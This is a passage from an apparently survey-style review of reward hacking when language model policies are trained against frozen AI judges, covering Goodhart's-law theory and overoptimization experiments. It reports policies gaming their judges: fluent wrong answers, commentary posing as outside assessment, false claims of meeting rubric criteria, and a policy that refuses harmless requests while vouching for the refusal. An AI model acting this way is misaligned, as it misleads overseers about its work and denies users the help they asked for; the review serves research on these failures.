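The exploit must also outscore honest work, since a tie leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. So a judge with a maximum score that honest answers regularly reach is much safer than one with no maximum. This protection fails on hard problems. Suppose correct answers are one in a million, exploits are one in 10,000, and both get the top score while everything else gets 0. Exploits then outnumber correct answers by 100 to 1 among the top scorers, and after strong training about 99% of the policy's answers are exploits.

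The tie also depends on the KL penalty. Dymetman points out that without it, every policy whose outputs the judge always accepts scores equally well on the objective, even one that always gives the same output. The objective then doesn't favour correct answers over exploits, and the outcome depends on the details of training. Dymetman argues that even with a penalty, real models tend to concentrate on a few accepted outputs as β shrinks, because they cannot match the ideal distribution exactly.

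The need for a lead also means that some large errors are harmless. If a judge adds 3 points to every answer, all its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly and the ideal policy is unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the ideal policy is unchanged even if the addition differs from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for all answers to one prompt. So a judge with a 100% error rate can be much safer to train against than one with a 0.01% error rate.

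Finally, the effect requires that nothing outside the judge corrects its errors. Suppose a reliable check replaces the judge on a random 20% of outputs and gives exploits 0 and honest answers 6. The exploit's average score falls from 10 to 8, and its share at β = 0.25 falls from 99.9% to 23%. If the check covers 40% of outputs, the exploit's average falls to 6, the same as an honest answer's.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that contained deliberate errors, and tried using a correct checker at some of the steps. Using it at one step in ten mostly repaired the damage when an error had only stalled progress, but they needed it at every second step when an error had made accuracy collapse. In most cases the policies kept triggering the error but learned to give correct answers while doing so.

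A person reading the outputs can also correct the judge's errors. An exploit that was nearly impossible to find before training is hard to miss once it makes up 69% of outputs. But if it fools people as well as the judge, they won't recognize it, however common it is.

### Redrawn noise and stable errors

All of these calculations assume that if the judge misjudges an output once, it will misjudge it the same way every time. A judge whose mistakes vary randomly from one query to the next affects training quite differently.

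Egashira and colleagues define random noise as error whose probability depends only on whether the output is correct. The policy cannot influence the rate of this error, so it stays constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on what the output contains, so its rate can change as the policy's outputs change. In one of their experiments, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50.

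Suppose a judge gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones but reverses its verdict at random 20% of the time. Over many queries, correct answers average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. A wrong answer may score 1 once, and training will then make it slightly more likely, but it will probably score 0 the next time. All wrong answers have the same average, so none of them is an exploit that the policy can move towards.

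The noise weakens the signal by shrinking the lead of correct answers from 1 to 0.6. In the formula for the optimum, this has the same effect as dividing β by 0.6. If 10% of answers are correct at the start and β = 0.2, the ideal policy is correct 94% of the time with a perfect judge. With the noisy judge it is correct 69% of the time, which is still a large improvement on 10%.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) generalizes this into a prediction about J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. When J is positive, accuracy improves, and without a KL penalty, noise affects only how fast it improves. When J is zero, there is no systematic progress, and when J is negative, the policy gets worse. With a KL penalty, training settles at an intermediate point.

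Experiments mostly support the idea that random errors slow learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the reward was reversed on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, still went from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4, for which the theory predicts only slower learning.

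Suppose that on the hard filtering task, the developer accepts an answer only if it passes the judge's check twice. If the judge's errors are independent on each check, good answers pass both checks 90% of the time and bad ones once in 10,000, so the share of accepted answers that are good rises from 9% to 90%. If the errors are stable, the second check gives the same verdicts as the first and the share stays at 9%.

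Real judges make errors that are partly random and partly consistent. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on answers to two sets of questions. On the mathematics set, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking a majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Majority voting filters out errors that vary from verdict to verdict but reinforces those that recur in most of them. If verdicts are independent, a wrong answer that passes a single verdict 30% of the time passes a vote of nine only 10% of the time, while one that passes 60% of the time passes the vote 73% of the time.

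A frozen judge tends to make stable errors. It gives essentially the same score each time it reads the same text, unless the developer has it write out its reasoning with some randomness. Even then, each output has an average score, and over many queries training responds to that average.

Training spreads a stable error only if the error also recurs across outputs. If a judge misreads one 500-word essay for no discernible reason, the policy will almost never write that essay again. But if it overrates every essay that opens with a certain phrase, training can reward the phrase thousands of times, on any topic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses that the errors of deployed test suites persist from one query to the next but are specific to particular tasks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, programming tests with such errors inflated the training score, but the amount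 of wrongly rewarded code did not grow over 800 steps.

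## What theory proves about optimizing an imperfect score

The worked examples so far assumed a fixed amount by which the exploit outscores honest answers. Theorists instead make general assumptions about a score's errors and work out what happens to true quality as selection for high scores grows stronger. Under some assumptions quality keeps rising, and under others only the score does. Researchers often discuss these results under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

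### Errors that are independent of quality

In the simplest model, an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers that score 4 then have an average true quality of 2, because quality and error have the same distribution and so each accounts for half of the score on average.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer still helps in this case, but the chosen answer is usually worse than its score. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true quality of 2.3. A perfect judge would choose an answer with an average quality of 3.2. If the errors are three times as spread out as true quality, quality accounts for only a tenth of the score, and the chosen answer's true quality averages about 1.0. A random answer averages 0, so even this poor judge is worth using,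 and drawing more answers keeps improving the average result.

### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a bell curve, but not under every distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. Wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, since some people are thousands of times richer than average. Height is not, since nobody is twice as tall as average.

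*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the gain from selecting high-scoring answers can vanish. When the score's error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of accepted answers falls back to the average of all answers as the acceptance threshold rises.

For example, suppose quality is standard normal and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. To score above 20, an answer of average quality needs an error above 20. An answer of quality 3 needs an error above only 17, which is 1.6 times as likely, but such answers are about 90 times rarer. At a threshold of 200, the error needed by an answer of quality 3 is only 1.05 times as likely as the one needed by an average answer. Average true quality is therefore about 0.15 among answers scoring above 20 and about 0.015 among those scoring above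 200. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the same pattern as a negative correlation between score and goal among the top scores, which it finds when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

How the two tails compare matters more than how heavy they are. If quality and error had the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, each would still account for half of a high score on average. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error's tail shrinks faster than every exponential and quality has no upper limit, a high enough threshold can make average quality as high as one likes.

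The bad case can occur even if the policy stays close to its starting point. With the 1/x³ errors above, about one answer in a billion scores over 1,000. A policy that raises the share of such answers to 1% increases its average score by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the share of answers that score over 100,000 to 0.01% gains at least as much, with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats. By shifting ever smaller shares of its output to ever higher-scoring answers, a policy can keep the gain in score while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero and its true quality hardly changes. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x) instead, either change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

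These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training under an ordinary KL penalty would increase both the score and the KL divergence. Best-of-n cannot produce these policies, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that under best-of-n the selected score grows no faster than a power of log n, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails but not power laws. This bound doesn't guarantee that the selected answer is good, since an error in its score may be the reason it was selected.

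The catastrophe in the theorem depends on heavy-tailed errors, and it is probably not the main danger for today's judges. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the starting model and gain only about 0.02 points, although a stronger search might find higher scores. A judge that grades from 0 to 9 cannot have heavy-tailed scores, because its scores are bounded.

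It is less safe to assume that a judge's errors are independent of quality than to assume they are light-tailed, because its errors usually depend on the kind of answer it reads. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the judge makes errors only on ordinary answers, those with quality between −1 and 1. These errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores still go almost entirely to ordinary answers. An answer of quality 1 needs an error of 9 to score 10, and that is far more common than an answer of quality 10. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average quality as 0, but working through the example gives 1, the top of the ordinary range. With either value, average quality stops improving as scores rise, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were equally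 light-tailed but independent of quality.

### Scores that omit something of value

Errors also depend on quality when a score leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where several valued attributes compete for limited resources and the score counts only some of them.

One example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four amounts. Because attention is limited, the squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with amounts of 1, 5, 5 and 7, for a score of 6 and a true value of 18. Moving to 5, 5, 5 and 5 raises the score to 10 and the true value to 20. But the score is highest at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0,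 where the score and the true value are both 14.1, so the true value is lower than it was at the start.

At the score's maximum, every attribute the score omits is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the score counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem also assumes, roughly, that no attribute can go to an extreme while true value stays above a fixed level. Then, for any chosen level of true value, however low, maximizing the score leaves true value below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof takes the highest-scoring state at or above the chosen level and shows that reducing an omitted attribute slightly would free resources to raise the score further, so the score's maximum must be at a state below that level.

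A judge of 300-word medical answers could fit this model. If it rewards clarity and warmth but gives no credit for warnings about side effects, every warning uses words that could have raised the score. The theorem does not apply if the warnings make an answer clearer, or if the policy stops well short of the maximum score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can gain from the system if they keep revising the score, which is impossible with a frozen judge.

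The model covers only scores that completely ignore an attribute. Neth argued that scores that respond to every attribute but are simpler than human values also deserve study. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this criticism in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and find a condition under which optimizing some of these scores is catastrophic too.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a score must convey about people's preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. They compare an agent that acts at random with one that maximizes an arbitrary score. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a random score might make the world unrecognizable. They prove that when maximizing an arbitrary score is much worse than acting at random,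 a fixed score leads to catastrophe unless it contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Roughly, b yes-or-no answers can single out at most 2^b scores, so b must be very large if almost all scores lead a capable agent to a terrible outcome.

They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Their conditions are plausible for an agent that runs an energy grid, one of their examples, but harder to defend for a policy that writes short stories, because the worst it can produce is a bad story.

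### When sampling more answers stops helping

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study selection in a model simple enough to analyse with formulas. Answers are numbers, and the judge gives higher scores to numbers closer to its own target, which may differ from the correct value. Suppose the policy's answers follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, the correct answer is 1, and the judge's target is 3. Keeping the highest-scoring answer gives these results:

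| Answers sampled | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| No limit | 4.0 |

With a few samples, the answer closest to 3 is usually near 1, so a judge with the wrong target still helps. As the number of samples grows, the selected answer gets closer to 3, and by 100 samples the developer would do better to pick an answer at random.

Halder and Pehlevan study a softer kind of selection that favours high scores without always taking the top one. They prove that a best number of samples exists when the judge's target is far enough from the truth. When the target is close to the truth, more samples always help. In slides on the work, they state more generally that selection helps when higher scores go with smaller losses, but that strong selection can backfire if losses also tend to be larger where scores are far from their average.

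A less accurate judge sometimes produces a better outcome. Soft selection moves the answer only part of the way to the judge's target, so a target slightly beyond the correct value can bring the answer closer to correct. At a different level of selection pressure, the same error can make the outcome worse.

Halder and Pehlevan checked the predictions on school mathematics problems, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write solutions and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a simple prompt to judge them. With this judge, error was lowest at a finite number of samples. With a stronger judge that checked each step of the reasoning, error fell almost steadily as samples increased. They call the agreement with their theory qualitative, since real answers are not numbers drawn from a bell curve.

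Stroebl and colleagues calculated that, for programming problems checked by imperfect tests, the best number of attempts was three or fewer, even if computing cost nothing. This is probably because a model solves the problems it can early on, so later attempts mostly add chances for a faulty program to pass the tests. If a faulty program did ten times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model.

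### Why an accurate judge can still be unsafe to optimize

A judge whose score could never mislead would avoid these problems. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is a demanding requirement. It defines a score and the true reward as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

A judge that ranks every answer correctly can still fail this test. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge scores them 2, 1.5 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer has an average score of 1.5 and an average quality of 1. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both. The first policy gets the higher score, although the second has the higher average quality.

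Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may mix their outputs freely, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for individual outcomes, with the policy's probabilities as weights. Two such sums can agree on the direction of every change only if they are the same apart from scale and a constant. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum does not remove this restriction.

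The result is weaker when there are finitely many policies, since some useful unhackable score then always exists. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

Low error is not enough either. Cross and colleagues consider a finite set of possible outcomes, with values from 0 to 1, and a score that may disagree with human values on a limited share of them. If people consider no outcome perfect, a single disagreement can make a score catastrophic, meaning that fully optimizing it always leads to the worst outcome. To prove this, they take a correct score and change the value of the worst outcome to 1. In their railway example, two switches have four possible settings, one of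 which makes two trains collide. A score that matches human values on the other three settings but gives the collision 1.0 is catastrophic. With a million outcomes, the same mistake would be a disagreement rate of 0.0001%.

Perfect outcomes give some protection against a catastrophic score. If people give k outcomes a value of 1, a score is catastrophic only if it is too low for all k of them and too high for a bad one, which takes k + 1 disagreements with people's values. This fits the earlier finding that a judge is safer if honest answers regularly reach its maximum score.

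In general, how much harm a judge's errors cause depends on coverage, which measures how well the data used to fit or test the judge represent the outputs the policy later produces. Suppose the exploit that starts at one output in 10,000 deserves a 0 but scores 10, and the judge is right about everything else. The judge's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs is then only 0.1. If a policy always produces the exploit, it becomes 10,000 times as common and the error on the policy's outputs is 10. The error has grown by a factor of 100, the square root of 10,000.

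*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives bounds on regret, the shortfall in true quality compared with the best policy. Each bound multiplies the judge's estimation error by a coverage term. One method in the paper, pessimism, subtracts a penalty from the score of any policy that the data cover poorly. Its regret then depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and a poorly covered exploit does much less damage. The guarantee is weak if the best policy is unlike anything in the data.

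### Four forms of Goodhart's law

None of these proofs depends on the judge having goals. Every step would still hold if the judge were replaced with a printed table of the same scores. Whether the optimizer has goals may matter, though, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) helps show where goals come in. It describes a regulator who has a goal and selects using a metric. In training against a judge, the developer is the regulator and the judge's score is the metric.

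In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error, as in the bell-curve example. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those where people observed the link between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Similarly, a judge fitted to answers of ordinary length might fail on a 10,000-word answer.

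In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the metric in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Gao and colleagues suggest that informative answers may tend to be long, so a reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Training a policy against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

Only adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In a well-known and possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The equivalent in training would be a policy that deliberately manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, but expected that later models might. They warned that the 2022 measurements might then no longer be a reliable guide.

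In all four forms, the metric is just a function that assigns a number to each case. It has no aims, even in the cobra example, where the breeders did. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the score, not of the optimizer's intent. That is slightly too strong for the adversarial form, because intent affects how quickly the policy finds the judge's errors, though the errors are still in the judge.

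### Worst cases and trained networks

Much of this theory concerns what could happen, so it is fair to question what it implies about trained networks. Cross and colleagues' catastrophic scores give the worst outcome the highest value, a mistake that a judge fitted to thousands of human choices has no particular reason to make. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and consider their own definition arguably too strict. Under that definition, a dishwashing score is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

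Wahi also distinguishes the policies a method could represent from those a particular optimizer finds. How far a policy moves from its starting point does not alone determine the harm, because it can move far in directions where the judge is accurate, or move slightly and reach an exploit. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selecting among sampled answers, where true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

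The sceptic is right that the existence theorems do not predict failure, but they do show that a judge's high accuracy on a test does not make it safe to optimize against without limit. To draw that conclusion, a developer also needs a premise about which errors the judge makes or which outputs the policy can reach. The bell-curve and heavy-tail calculations and Halder and Pehlevan's model concern averages rather than worst cases, and the main prediction of that model held for real language models.

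Skalse and colleagues also cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and trained agents on them. Optimization led to reward hacking in five. Those rewards were not language model judges, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often a judge would fail. Still, it is far from both the certain failure in the most pessimistic theorems and the safety that a sceptic might hope for.

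## Experiments with frozen judges as the only reward

Researchers have tested language model judges directly since 2022. In the clearest experiments, a frozen judge supplies the whole reward and a gold standard measures quality. Most of the policies learned to exploit their judge, but the loss in quality ranged from almost nothing to near-total collapse.

### The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments

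Gao and colleagues studied how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before true quality falls. Their gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained judges of different sizes on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each judge, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

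With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the judge's score kept climbing. Two short formulas fit the gold curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d).

The constant a mostly determines the early gains, and b determines how strongly the judge's errors then reduce quality. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

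Suppose that for best-of-n, a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. The gold score peaks at d = 3, or 9 nats, and returns to its starting level at d = 6, or 36 nats. Reaching 9 nats takes about 22,000 samples per prompt, but reaching 36 would take more than 10 quadrillion. A developer who uses best-of-n will therefore never reach the point where the gold score has lost all its gains, while reinforcement learning can go much further along its own curve.

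Larger judges were safer. In the reinforcement learning formula, a was nearly the same for judges of every size, while b shrank steadily as the judge grew. Small changes in b have a large effect because the peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the best gain from 1.4 to 1.8.

More training data for the judge also helped, but slowly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the judges did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 sampled answers per prompt. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the two were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak gain by only about 40%.

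Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on, since independent, normally distributed errors could have slowed the gains but not reversed them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same pattern appears in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula also fits there.

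### Exploitation from the start

In Wang's experiments, the judges barely helped even at first. They were ordinary chat models with no special training and no access to the reference answers. Wang tested 12 pairings of policies, with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and judges from four open model families. Before each run, Wang set the pass mark so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers, then tracked how many wrong answers also passed.

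| Policy | Judge | False positive rate before training | False positive rate in steps 101–150 | Accuracy before training | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5B | OLMo 2, 7B | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 0.5B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
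| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Accuracy here is the share of 200 unseen problems that the policy solves with its most likely answer. The false positive rate rose in all 12 pairings, and average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points, about one standard error. In the worst case, with a judge of 1 billion parameters, the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, and by the end the judge accepted essentially all of the policy's answers to the unseen problems.

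Accuracy could also stay flat because the policy had nothing left to learn, so Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges caused its failure to improve in the earlier runs. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, and the interval included zero, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is weak evidence against that judge. The large falls in the 0.5B policy's accuracy are much stronger evidence, because it still scored 32% at step 150 when trained with the answer key.

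The answers sampled during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, so a developer watching these runs might have thought they were working. The 0.5B policy's accuracy rose from about 22% to between 29% and 47% under most judges. Wang found that in the four pairings checked, this was mostly because the policy gave its most likely answer more often. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy's sampled answers were 13 points more accurate, but its most likely answers were only 0.4 points more accurate. Training on the answer key had the same early effect.

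This differs from the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiments, training improved the policy's answers until the policy began producing answers that the judges scored unreliably. Wang's judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training began, so the policy could find exploits without first changing how it answered. When the 0.5B policy was trained against the 3B judge, the false positive rate rose 30% of the way from its starting value to 100% in about 17 steps. Most of the exploits were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic.

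### Convincing wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found the same pattern with a different training method. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. Since the model was its own judge, Zhou also had a frozen copy of the original model grade a smaller sample. The frozen copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after. When the reward came from the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's scores for the answers did not diverge from their correctness.

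Zhou also worked out how far they can pull away. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy is

The share of answers the judge accepts minus the share of answers that are right equals (share of answers that are wrong) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of answers that are right) × (share of right answers rejected).

The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. The 4B model was wrong 79% of the time because Zhou had told it to answer without working through the problem, and its gap reached 73.5 points. When it could reason step by step, it was wrong 16% of the time before training, and the gap after training was 9 points. On a set of factual questions where it was wrong 11% of the time, there was no gap.

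This limits the danger for a policy that is nearly always right. But training can lower the policy's accuracy and so raise the limit, as training against several of Wang's judges did. Developers also have the most to gain from training on problems the policy often gets wrong, where a judge can do the most harm.

Exploitation did not always occur, even where there was room for it. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. The judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no clear change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

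Selecting outputs with a judge can inflate its acceptance rate even without training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and kept the one its own judge preferred. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the share that passed their tests from 27% to 29%, but widened the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the pass rate from 20 percentage points to 59.

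### When the gold judge is misled too

Wang's judges were weak and untrained. Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge carefully fitted to a good standard would remain reliable when a policy was trained against it. They trained their judges on about 164,000 scores from a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the gold judge and 100 is perfect agreement, their largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, scored 87.8.

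Every policy they trained against this kind of judge, which gives a score without reasoning first, still ended up severely overoptimized. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from the training judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, in line with Gao and colleagues' results. Giving the 14B judge a rubric written by the gold judge raised agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent the fall.

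Judges that wrote out their reasoning before scoring did not solve the problem, though they seemed to at first. Liu and colleagues trained these judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. Policies trained against them improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly reached very high gold scores. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one such policy and found the same trick in all of them. The policy refused a harmless request and surrounded the refusal with text vouching for it, so a user who asked for an essay on good habits would not have received one.

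The trick also worked on judges that had no part in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded here by GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, without success.

The judges' agreement scores on a fixed test set did not predict these failures. A 4B judge that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.94, and an 8B judge that had learned to reason without those examples scored 85.99. Despite the similar scores, policies trained against the 4B judge got high scores from the gold judge by misleading it, while those trained against the 8B judge got high scores only from the 8B judge itself.

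The result also weakens the evidence from other experiments that use a model as the gold standard. A falling gold score is still good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising one may only mean that the policy has found an error both judges share. Wang's and Zhou's experiments avoid this problem because they use an answer key, which the policy's arguments can't change.

Changing a judge's instructions can sometimes reveal inflated scores. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy trained on rubrics increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the requested explanation was missing. When a judge regraded answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

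### Judge quality or the policy's lead

The largest experiment of this kind used commercial models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's verdicts.) The frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve 67% of the problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer than that but soon solved more.

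Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers, and then declined while the reward kept rising. The policy had therefore become more accurate than the judge before exploitation took over, a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues reported. Later in training, nearly every answer contained commentary written to look like someone else's assessment of that answer. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

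Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it sooner. They say the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) likewise models the success of oversight in terms of the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees.

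The damage from training against a frozen judge may depend on how much more capable the policy is than the judge, or on the judge's quality alone. In the first case, any frozen judge will eventually fail as policies get stronger. In the second, a good enough judge could work for several generations of policies. Weakening the judge can't show which explanation is right, because it lowers the judge's quality and widens the gap in capability at the same time.

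Wang tried to separate the two by varying both models. One experiment compared a 0.5B policy trained against a 3B judge with a 1.5B policy trained against a 7B judge. The 3B judge was further ahead of its policy, both in size (6.3 times as large, against 4.9) and in measured skill, so it should have lasted at least as long if the difference matters most. But its false positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, while the 7B judge's took about 90. A second comparison gave a similar result, with 19 steps against 37.

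Across the 12 pairings, the final depth of exploitation tended to be lower when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. For the difference in skill between judge and policy, the correlation was −0.30 and the interval included zero. Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to show that one measure predicts exploitation better than the other. A judge's size is also a poor guide to its quality. Against the same policy, the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters in the table ended with false positive rates of 0.47, 0.76 and 0.89.

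None of these experiments directly tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it could solve about as many of the problems as the policy. It failed at about the same pace as a judge the same size as the policy, but the same-size judge ended up accepting 98% of wrong answers, so the smaller one could hardly have done worse.

The results from Engels and colleagues support the capability-gap view less than their framework suggests. They had models play games such as hiding and detecting flaws in code, but did not train any policy against a judge. In two of the four games, the outcome depended mainly on the overseer and little on the strength of the model being overseen.

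Other experiments vary only the policy, and their results conflict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies of different sizes against the same reasoning judge. The 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 steps, compared with 320 for the 4B policy. The two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training. But Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters under one judge. The share of newly credited rubric criteria that a reference panel rejected grew at a similar rate for all three during training.

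Zhou's figures complicate the case for using a better judge. Before training, the 8B model accepted 44% of its own wrong answers, while the 4B model accepted 65%. After training, the 8B model accepted 93% and the 4B model 89%, though the 8B judge also faced a better policy.

For judges at least as capable as their policies, Wang's results better support the explanation based on the judge's own quality. But that quality depends partly on the policy being judged. All four judges that Wang paired with both Qwen2.5 policies were worse at telling the larger policy's correct answers from its wrong ones. The 3B judge ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 84% of the time for the 0.5B policy and 81% for the 1.5B policy. If this pattern continues as policies improve, a frozen judge's quality will fall even though the judge itself stays the same, and the two explanations will lead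 to much the same predictions.

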